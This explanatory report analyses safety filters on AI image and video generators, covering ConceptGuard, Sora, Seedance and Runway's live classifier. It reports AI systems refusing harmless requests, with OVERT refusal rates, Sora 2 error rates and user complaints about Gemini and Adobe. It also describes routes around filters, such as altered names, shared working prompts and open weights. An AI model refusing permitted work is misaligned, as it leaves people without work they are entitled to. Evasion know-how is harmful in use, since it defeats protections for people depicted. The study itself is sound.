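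Replacing the forbidden words with synonyms, or with wording that a program had tuned to hide them, changed ConceptGuard's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The combination with Latent Guard also stayed above 98% on these prompts, even though Latent Guard had caught only 17% of forbidden prompts in the test by Wang and colleagues. The scores were probably this high because the researchers had trained both detectors on prompts from the same collection as these test prompts. On 2,085 inputs adapted from another collection, ConceptGuard scored 96.0% and the combination 83.7%.

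In a second experiment, the researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the generator CogVideoX with different safeguards. Another AI model judged the videos.

| Safeguard | Harmful videos out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| SAFREE, which changes only the prompt's numbers | 80 |
| Editing the picture only | 62 |
| Changing both, using concepts from one fixed category | 60–68 |
| ConceptGuard, changing both | 10 |

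The fourth row serves as a control because its concepts came from a fixed category regardless of the request. They were often irrelevant, yet the number of harmful videos still fell by about a quarter to a third. Part of ConceptGuard's effect therefore probably comes from altering the request, whichever concepts are used, but most of it comes from choosing the right ones.

This is evidence against the idea that only removal works, because CogVideoX kept everything it had learned. But it is weak evidence about cartoon characters, because the 200 concepts are broad subjects such as bombing and bribery. ConceptGuard compares each request with a fixed list of these concepts, so someone would again have to decide which names of a studio's characters to include.

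False alarms would be common too. If both error rates were 2.4% and one request in a hundred broke the rule, 71% of the program's interventions would alter a harmless video, and the user might never learn why the result looked odd.

ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced on 31 July that the company's model Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips in one request. Fifty files make 1,225 pairs, not counting the prompt, and any pair could be harmful together even if each file is harmless alone.

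### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, a day after it published the safeguards description quoted above. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, the company wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power, which all the leading AI companies were short of. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. The closure also ended an agreement for Disney to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company, before any money had changed hands.

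*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. Daily users had peaked at around a million and soon fallen to less than half that, so the loss came to more than $2 per user per day. The app and website closed on 26 April, and the API was due to close on 24 September.

None of the stated reasons for Sora's closure concerns moderation. Users had complained bitterly when OpenAI began blocking characters, and some may have left because of it, but the decline in downloads has other possible causes, such as the novelty wearing off. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether Sora's filters worked.

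### Seedance and the Hollywood studios

In February 2026, soon after ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Seedance 2.0, the film-maker Ruairí Robinson posted a 15-second clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop infringing the studios' rights. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes this as the association's first such letter to a major AI company.

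ByteDance added safeguards to Seedance 2.0 before releasing it internationally through its video editor CapCut. The Next Web (2026) reports that the model would no longer generate videos from uploaded images or clips that contained real faces, and that ByteDance had hired an outside company to try to break the protections. Blocking every real face also stops people from animating photographs of themselves. But the system only has to detect a face, not identify it, and the wording of the prompt can't affect that.

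On 17 August, two and a half weeks after Seedance 2.5 launched, ByteDance and the association announced an agreement on safeguards for ByteDance's video and image models. Knapp (2026), in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, notes that they gave few details.

The trade publication Deadline then reported on research that found the new version was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood's property. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a short summary of Deadline's exclusive, says the blocking succeeded. *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, from the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, specifically mentions fake videos of Cruise and Pitt.

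Neither account gives the number of attempts, the share that Seedance blocked or the kinds of wording that the researchers tried. These details matter because Sora 2 also blocked plain requests. If the researchers used only ordinary names, the result shows that ByteDance had introduced a filter. To show that the filter was hard to evade, they would also have had to try altered names, indirect descriptions and uploaded pictures. The finding does show a change from February, when users could easily get videos of celebrities.

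### Stopping a video while someone watches

Live generation weakens the output check because the user sees the frames as the model produces them. Runway addressed this by sending frames to a fast classifier during the stream, an approach it described in September 2026 as it prepared to release its live models.

The classifier is CoPE-B, from Zentropi. It has 25.2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 3.8 billion of them at each step, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller model while retaining more of the information stored in a large one.

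The average review takes less than half a second, but at 24 frames per second a viewer can see up to 12 frames in that time. The viewer may see more if a review takes longer than average or if the system doesn't check every frame. In Runway's tests, the input check stopped the most problematic content before the stream began. Borderline prompts were more likely to pass, and some produced glimpses of nudity before the classifier stopped the stream.

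When a service shows video live, users can record the screen before the final check blocks the download. A glimpse of prohibited video is a minor failure for most purposes, but someone who wants a forged or sexual picture of a real person needs only one frame. The input check therefore has to be stricter for live video than for a service that shows nothing until the whole clip has passed.

### Accounts and logs

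People who try to evade these filters are in a different position from spammers, partly because the platform has more information about them. Botnet operators sent spam from thousands of other people's computers, but a prompt writer usually has an account, and the platform can record every prompt, refusal and finished video linked to it.

OpenAI used automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse on Sora, and penalised the users responsible. Runway similarly suspends repeat offenders. There is some evidence that such penalties deter people. The user who told 404 Media about a way around Sora's filters asked to remain anonymous for fear of losing access.

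Other users were less worried, and filled a Reddit forum about Sora with videos that had got past the filters, often including the prompts. A prompt that worked for one person could then work for thousands of others on the first try, leaving no series of refusals on their accounts. The platform can also see published prompts and add them to its filter's training data, as Lowd and Meek did with padded spam.

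### What an attempt costs

In 2008, sending a million spam messages cost about $80. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives a price of $0.30 per second for Seedance 2.0 through another company's service. At that price, a ten-second clip costs $3, about as much as sending 37,500 spam messages did.

Platforms limit free attempts because video is expensive to generate. Users of the Sora app got about five free ten-second clips a day, while subscribers paid $20 or $200 a month for longer or better ones. Seedance 2.0 was free to try in February 2026, though ByteDance still paid to generate the videos.

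A spammer needs a small share of an enormous number of messages to succeed, but a prompt writer may need only one video. If a platform's catch rate is *r* and the attempts are independent, the average number of attempts needed for one success is 1 / (1 − *r*), and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − *r*ⁿ. The table shows the results for *n* = 35 (five attempts a day for a week), assuming the service charges $3 for every attempt, including refused ones.

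| Catch rate | Average attempts needed | Average cost | Chance of success within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | $30 | 97% |
| 97% | 33 | $100 | 66% |
| 99% | 100 | $300 | 30% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $3,000 | 3% |

A catch rate of 97% would stop most attempts, but a moderately patient user would probably still succeed within a week. If the platform closed an account at the tenth refusal, the user's chance of succeeding before then would be only 26% at the same catch rate. The user could open another account, which is easier on a free service than on one that requires a bank card.

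The attempts aren't really independent, so someone who learns from each refusal will do better than the figures in the table, and someone who keeps varying the same bad idea will do worse.

### Feedback

Spammers rarely knew which messages had reached an inbox, and Lowd and Meek needed more than 60,000 tests even when they assumed that a spammer could find out.

A video platform reports the result of every attempt. Sora's refusal message also gave the reason, a possible similarity to third-party content. This helps an innocent user who doesn't know what was wrong with the prompt, but it also shows someone trying to evade the filter which part to change. If the prompt gets through, the user can see how closely the video matches what they wanted.

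Users also get feedback faster now. A Sora clip took minutes to generate. RADII's *AI Gone Wild* reports that Robinson's fight scene needed only a two-line prompt and probably less than a minute. With live generation, users start to see the result almost immediately.

### The harm from a single success

One spam message that reaches an inbox does very little harm on average. The pharmacy campaign that Kanich and colleagues measured sent 12.4 million messages for every attempted purchase. By contrast, Robinson's single clip drew 1.7 million views on X, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*, and helped start a dispute between ByteDance and the American film industry.

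The clip shows how far one video can spread. It is probably not an example of evasion, since Seedance 2.0 seems to have allowed such requests at the time. The Taylor Swift images of 2024 were a clearer case of users getting around filters, and they did more harm to the person shown.

A video filter's average catch rate is a poor guide to the harm that remains. Halving the spam that gets through roughly halves the damage, but millions of people may watch the one video that a filter misses, and fixing the filter afterwards doesn't remove the copies.

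A platform can at least identify its own videos. Sora added a moving watermark to many of its videos and recorded their origin in the files, and OpenAI kept search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora. These measures help investigators and may deter users who don't want OpenAI to identify them, but they don't stop anyone from watching the videos.

### Moving to a model without filters

Unlike a spammer, who has to get past Gmail's filter to reach Gmail users, a prompt writer can choose a different generator. Developers have published the weights of several video models, including Open-Sora and CogVideoX, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without a platform's filters, accounts or logs. Facchiano and colleagues note that a person who has the weights can also bypass filters supplied with such a model.

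Running a large video model at home takes an expensive graphics card and some technical skill, and the freely available model may be worse than the commercial one. The difference isn't always large. In *SafeGen-Bench*, the commercial Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest quality score of the five models tested. It is unknown how many people switch to a home model after a platform refuses them.

Users may also be able to avoid CapCut's filter without misspelling anything, by using the same model through another company. ByteDance added safeguards to Seedance 2.0 in CapCut, but *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* noted that it was unclear whether they also covered the services of other companies that sold access to the model.

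Editing the weights before publication is one of the few protections that stay with a downloaded model. Even that may not be permanent. Facchiano and colleagues cite earlier work in which concepts that developers had erased from a generator came back.

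## Harmless prompts blocked by image and video platforms

A platform can make evasion harder by lowering the thresholds of its classifiers, but it then refuses more innocent users. In July 2025 someone used Adobe's image generator to make a ketchup advertisement in which a person laughs inside a cyclone of ketchup, and the system flagged the picture for gore. In a complaint titled *Unfair Content Flag & Loss of Credits for Ketchup Image Generation* (2025), the user explains that they deliberately made the ketchup bright, almost orange, so that it could not pass for blood. The user lost a large part of the month's credits, the units in which such services charge.

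### No single word to blame

A word list blocks text because of one string, which the user can often find. Doug Blackie got AOL's form to accept his entry by changing one letter. A classifier evaluates the whole request or the finished picture, so there may be no single string to find. In the ketchup case, the trigger was presumably what looked like a thick reddish liquid flying around a person.

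Adobe's written policy grades gore from mild to graphic by the amount of blood, the realism and the context. Ketchup isn't gore at any of these grades, but the classifier only approximates the policy, and users can't see where the two differ.

Platforms can also block a prompt because its subject seems to resemble a real person. In *Critical Usability Failure*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Gemini refused to draw the shadow of a king having his crown knocked off, and cited its rule on public figures. The prompt named nobody. Another user suspected that Google was afraid of offending a particular politician, which is plausible, but Gemini apparently didn't say whom the king resembled.

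The combination of words in a prompt sometimes seems to trigger a refusal. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Across the models tested, some refusals disappeared when the researchers tried again, and others when they explained that the content was fictional. Because these systems, unlike a word list, can give different answers to the same prompt, a user who rewords a prompt and succeeds can't be sure that the wording made the difference.

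*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching a blank image to a question made chatbots refuse more of the harmless questions that sounded risky, but no more of the neutral ones. It did not test video generators, though people who make videos often attach images to their prompts.

A picture can be ambiguous. Ma and colleagues give the example of a photograph of hands beside a knife, which could be the first frame of a cooking video or of a video about self-harm. A filter that blocks the photograph to prevent the self-harm video also blocks the cooking video.

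### The OVERT test

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of prompts for measuring how often image generators refuse harmless requests. It has 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, in nine categories. One harmless prompt asks for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

For seven categories, the researchers started from harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse and used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn them into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, the model wrote new prompts from instructions. The model then removed any prompts it classified as harmful. The researchers checked a sample of 100 prompts per category by hand and found that over 92% of those the model had classified as harmless were in fact harmless. Finally, they gave each prompt to another model, Chameleon-7B,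 eight times and kept the ones it refused often.

The image generators were tested on 200 harmless prompts per category and on unsafe versions of the same prompts. The ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 was tested by hand, with 100 prompts per category. The table shows how many of the harmless prompts four of the systems refused.

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro |
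|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, individuals | 36% | 7.5% | 88% | 14.5% |
| Privacy, organisations | 17.5% | 22% | 91% | 3% |
| Copyright | 9.5% | 5.5% | 47% | 3% |
| Discrimination | 13% | 11% | 28% | 34.5% |
| Self-harm | 18% | 9% | 10% | 35% |
| Sexual content | 68% | 34% | 36.5% | 62% |
| Illegal activities | 48% | 42.5% | 74% | 72.5% |
| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5% | 20% | 57% | 12.5% |
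| Violence | 32.5% | 15% | 34% | 86.5% |

The fifth system, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, refused 2% of the prompts on average. Its only filter compares the finished picture with a short list of forbidden concepts, most of them sexual. FLUX also checks the finished picture, but much more strictly, which probably explains why it refused most of the violent prompts but hardly any about copyright.

The next table compares the averages with the results on unsafe prompts. The last column counts refusals plus any pictures that at least two of three AI models judged harmless.

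| System | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts with a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and the refusal of harmless prompts, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. They call this a fundamental trade-off, which is a little too strong. The five averages in the table have a rank correlation of only 0.7, so the higher figure probably treats each system's results on different subjects as separate points. Part of the correlation would then come from differences between subjects, since every system was strictest about sexual content on the unsafe prompts and most were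 also fairly strict about it on the harmless ones.

DALL-E 3's API also did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX on both measures, which a different threshold alone could not explain. But the two versions of DALL-E 3 may differ only in their thresholds. Cheng and colleagues suspect that they share filters and that OpenAI made the ChatGPT version stricter because it served the general public.

Better filters are possible. *InGuard*, for instance, interfered with harmless prompts 57.5% to 73.5% less than conventional filters did, at no cost to safety.

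The results for illegal activities are harder to excuse. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the unsafe ones, and FLUX refused 72.5% and 58.4%, so both did worse than if they had refused prompts at random. In one pair, a scene from a video game about drug smuggling was refused, while the realistic version was allowed.

Some of the refusals in OVERT may have been reasonable. Stable Diffusion drew nearly everything, and the AI panel judged about 11% of its pictures from the "harmless" prompts to be harmful, and 22% of those in the copyright category. Cheng and colleagues also treat the educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, which a cautious company might not.

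They tried to reduce the refusals by having a language model rewrite the harmless prompts. For illegal activities, this cut refusals from 74% to 3% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT and from 48% to 2% for Imagen 3. But only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so many users would have received a picture they hadn't asked for. For sexual content, 66% kept their meaning, but Imagen 3 still refused half of them.

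### Ordinary prompts

OVERT's percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that a model had already refused. *AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write image prompts, used 7,200 prompts that weren't designed to trigger refusals. Flux-Pro refused five, all of which human experts found harmless, and the other generators in the study refused none. Even if only a quarter of the prompts went to Flux-Pro, it refused fewer than 0.3%, compared with 36% for FLUX1.1 Pro in OVERT. Cheng and colleagues had also set FLUX to its strictest level.

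A low false-block rate can be as misleading as a high one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety filters for AI models that take pictures as input, criticises an earlier paper that reported rates of 0.0% to 0.4%. The earlier researchers used only pictures that the filter had already classified as safe and replaced any prompt that set off a false alarm, so they removed most of the false blocks before counting them.

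### Sora 2's error rates

OpenAI published both error rates for video in its Sora 2 system card. The last column of the table gives the result of the base-rate formula if one request in a hundred breaks the rule.

| Rule | Unsafe content blocked | Harmless content let through | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 20% |
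| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 29% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 16% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 24% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 42% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 52% |

If 10,000 out of a million requests break the violence rule, the safeguards block 9,510 of them and miss 490. They also block 3% of the 990,000 harmless requests, or 29,700. About a quarter of the 39,210 blocks are therefore correct.

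This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's testers wrote the test prompts to provoke violations. The harmless videos in the violence row probably came close to breaking the rule, unlike most people's requests. If the false-block rate in ordinary use were 0.1%, there would be 990 false blocks instead of 29,700, and 91% of blocks would be correct.

The table could also understate the problem, since it covers only the check on finished videos. When the input check refuses a harmless prompt, no video is made, so the table doesn't include that refusal.

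The self-harm safeguards caught harmful content most often but also blocked harmless content most often, as one would expect if OpenAI had set a low threshold for that rule. The extremism safeguards did better than the violence safeguards on both measures, so thresholds can't explain every difference between the categories. Perhaps extremist flags and slogans are easier to recognise than the point at which a fight becomes too bloody.

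OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to users it believed might be under 18, and even stricter ones to any video made from an upload that seemed to show a minor. An adult whom OpenAI mistook for a teenager would have had more requests refused, probably without knowing why.

Some of the best-known complaints about Sora were about its rules rather than false blocks. Users who objected when OpenAI began refusing to generate cartoon characters were mostly against the rule itself, and a more accurate filter would have refused their prompts more often.

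### Complaints about Gemini

Complaints about Google's video model Gemini Omni Flash are more often about mistakes. *Omni Flash video generation is currently not usable*, a thread on Google's developer forum, begins with a user who asked for a porcelain statue in a museum in orbit. The system flagged the request as potentially harmful and kept the 30 credits. Another user reported that 90 of 100 attempts had failed, and an advertising creator could not get a video of a fictional character's wedding.

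Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that the company could not comment on why it was blocking certain videos. The person referred users to the general policy and told them they could request refunds through the billing system.

Threads like this attract people who have had trouble, and nobody else can check their prompts. The 90 failures may also have been variations on one idea. The thread is better evidence that users get no explanation, because the reply confirms it.

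The AI Downside's blog post *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that the Gemini app's rating in Google's app store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars after an update in late August, though the rating also reflects everything else in the update. Most of the complaints concern text, such as a "security risk" warning about a question on converting a document. The post also mentions one user's 26 tests, in which Gemini refused harmless character descriptions but drew explicit pictures. However, it gives two dates for the tests, one later than the post itself.

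Google has reason to worry about misses. On 30 July 2026 it announced that Google Earth users could generate imaginary landscapes of real places, and it withdrew the feature the next day. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that people were sharing images that appeared to break its policies. Google had also seen professionals use the feature for "a range of useful purposes", but they lost access too until the company could add stricter safeguards. The misses reached Google within a day through public screenshots, whereas a refused harmless prompt, such as the one for a porcelain statue, produces no picture to share.

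### Runway's new rules, refunds and appeals

Researchers at the University of Chicago studied the policies of generative AI platforms and more than a thousand Reddit posts about their moderation. Users generally said the platforms were good at blocking obviously malicious content. The frustrated users were people with innocent creative projects, such as fiction writers whose historical or fantasy scenes contained violence.

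Runway addressed that complaint in November 2026. Its March 2026 usage policy had prohibited "graphic violence" and gore without saying whether an ordinary film fight was allowed. *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026), the gen-ai.news newsletter's summary of Runway's announcement, says the company now explicitly accepts sword fights, shootouts and horror scenes. Runway still prohibits graphic gore without context, non-consensual scenarios and the sexualisation of minors.

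How much this changes for users is uncertain. According to the newsletter, the update was partly an attempt to bring the written rules closer to what Runway's systems already allowed. If the filters already allowed sword fights, the new wording won't reduce false blocks, and if they didn't, Runway also has to adjust the filters. The newsletter gives no error rates from before or after the change.

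Users can now also report both kinds of moderation error to Runway. They will probably report mostly false blocks, because someone who gets a forbidden video has little reason to complain. These reports should still be useful for training, because they cover cases that are hard to classify. Someone has to check them first, or people could weaken the filter by reporting correct blocks as mistakes.

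Until then, users had few ways to contest a refusal. Runway's *Why is my input getting content moderated?* explains that its support team can't switch off moderation for an account, project or topic, whatever the user intends. Runway's usage policy gives an email address for appeals, but only for people who think the company wrongly suspended their account. OpenAI similarly notified Sora users of enforcement actions and let them respond. The University of Chicago researchers found that few platforms explain exactly how to appeal.

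False blocks can add up until a harmless user is suspended. Runway's *Content Moderation System*, a guide for companies that connect their own software to its models, has the same rule on repeated refusals. Suppose the limit were ten refusals and the false-block rate for horror scenes were 3%, as in Sora's violence row. A director who requested 500 harmless clips would get 15 refusals on average and have about a 93% chance of reaching the limit. Someone requesting forbidden videos from a filter that catches 97% of them would reach it after about ten attempts. A limit on the share of requests refused would separate these two users much better than a limit on the number.

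The guide recommends that companies filter requests themselves before sending them to Runway. This protects their accounts, but it adds a second filter that also blocks some harmless prompts.

Refunds are a simpler remedy. An older version of the guide said that Runway returned the credits for refused requests but reserved the right to stop. Kaiber, a platform that offers several companies' video models, promises automatic refunds on its help page *Why was my generation blocked due to content moderation*. It also admits that users may get a moderation message when nothing in their request is inappropriate, and says that a request refused by one model may work in another.

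### When false blocks are worth accepting

Whether a platform should refuse a doubtful request depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *q* be the probability that the request breaks the rule, *H* the harm from letting a forbidden one through, and *c* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing does less harm on average if *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which is the same as

*q* > *c* / (*c* + *H*)

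If allowing one prompt that breaks the rule is as bad as blocking nine harmless ones, the platform should refuse any prompt with more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule. If it is as bad as blocking 999, the cutoff drops to 0.1%.

*H* is enormous for sexual images of real people, such as those of Taylor Swift, and above all for sexual images of children. OpenAI and Runway both apply stricter standards when a child appears in a video, which is hard to argue against even if some family videos are blocked as a result.

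The same argument doesn't justify a strict filter for film violence, where a miss usually means someone gets a bloodier clip than the policy allows. If one request in a hundred breaks the rule, lowering the false-block rate by one percentage point lets through 9,900 more harmless requests per million, while lowering the catch rate by one point lets through 100 more forbidden ones. A platform that could make both changes together should do so unless it considers a miss at least 99 times as bad as a false block. That ratio seems far too high for sword fights, so Runway's new policy is sensible if its filters follow it.

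A false block can do serious harm. Techzine reports that a Gemini update disrupted an app for trauma survivors by blocking the sensitive material that users needed to write about. That material was text, but a video filter could block a survivor's documentary in the same way. When a filter handles a language or script badly, it also blocks harmless prompts from the same people repeatedly.

False blocks may weaken enforcement. The advertising creator on Google's forum described spending most of the time self-censoring or looking for ways around the filter. When innocent users have to work around a filter, their accounts begin to look like those of people trying to get forbidden videos.

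A platform may be justified in refusing doubtful requests but not in punishing the users who send them. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for a sexual video of a real person, and Sora's published rates apply. Out of a million requests, the safeguards would correctly block 98 and falsely block about 24,000, so only 0.4% of the blocks would be correct. The platform could reasonably block that many harmless requests to prevent 98 such videos, but not suspend the users who sent them.

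Platforms can also lower *c*, which makes a strict filter easier to justify. A quick human review or a refund would help. Unlike an explanation, a refund reveals nothing about the filter to people who are trying to evade it.
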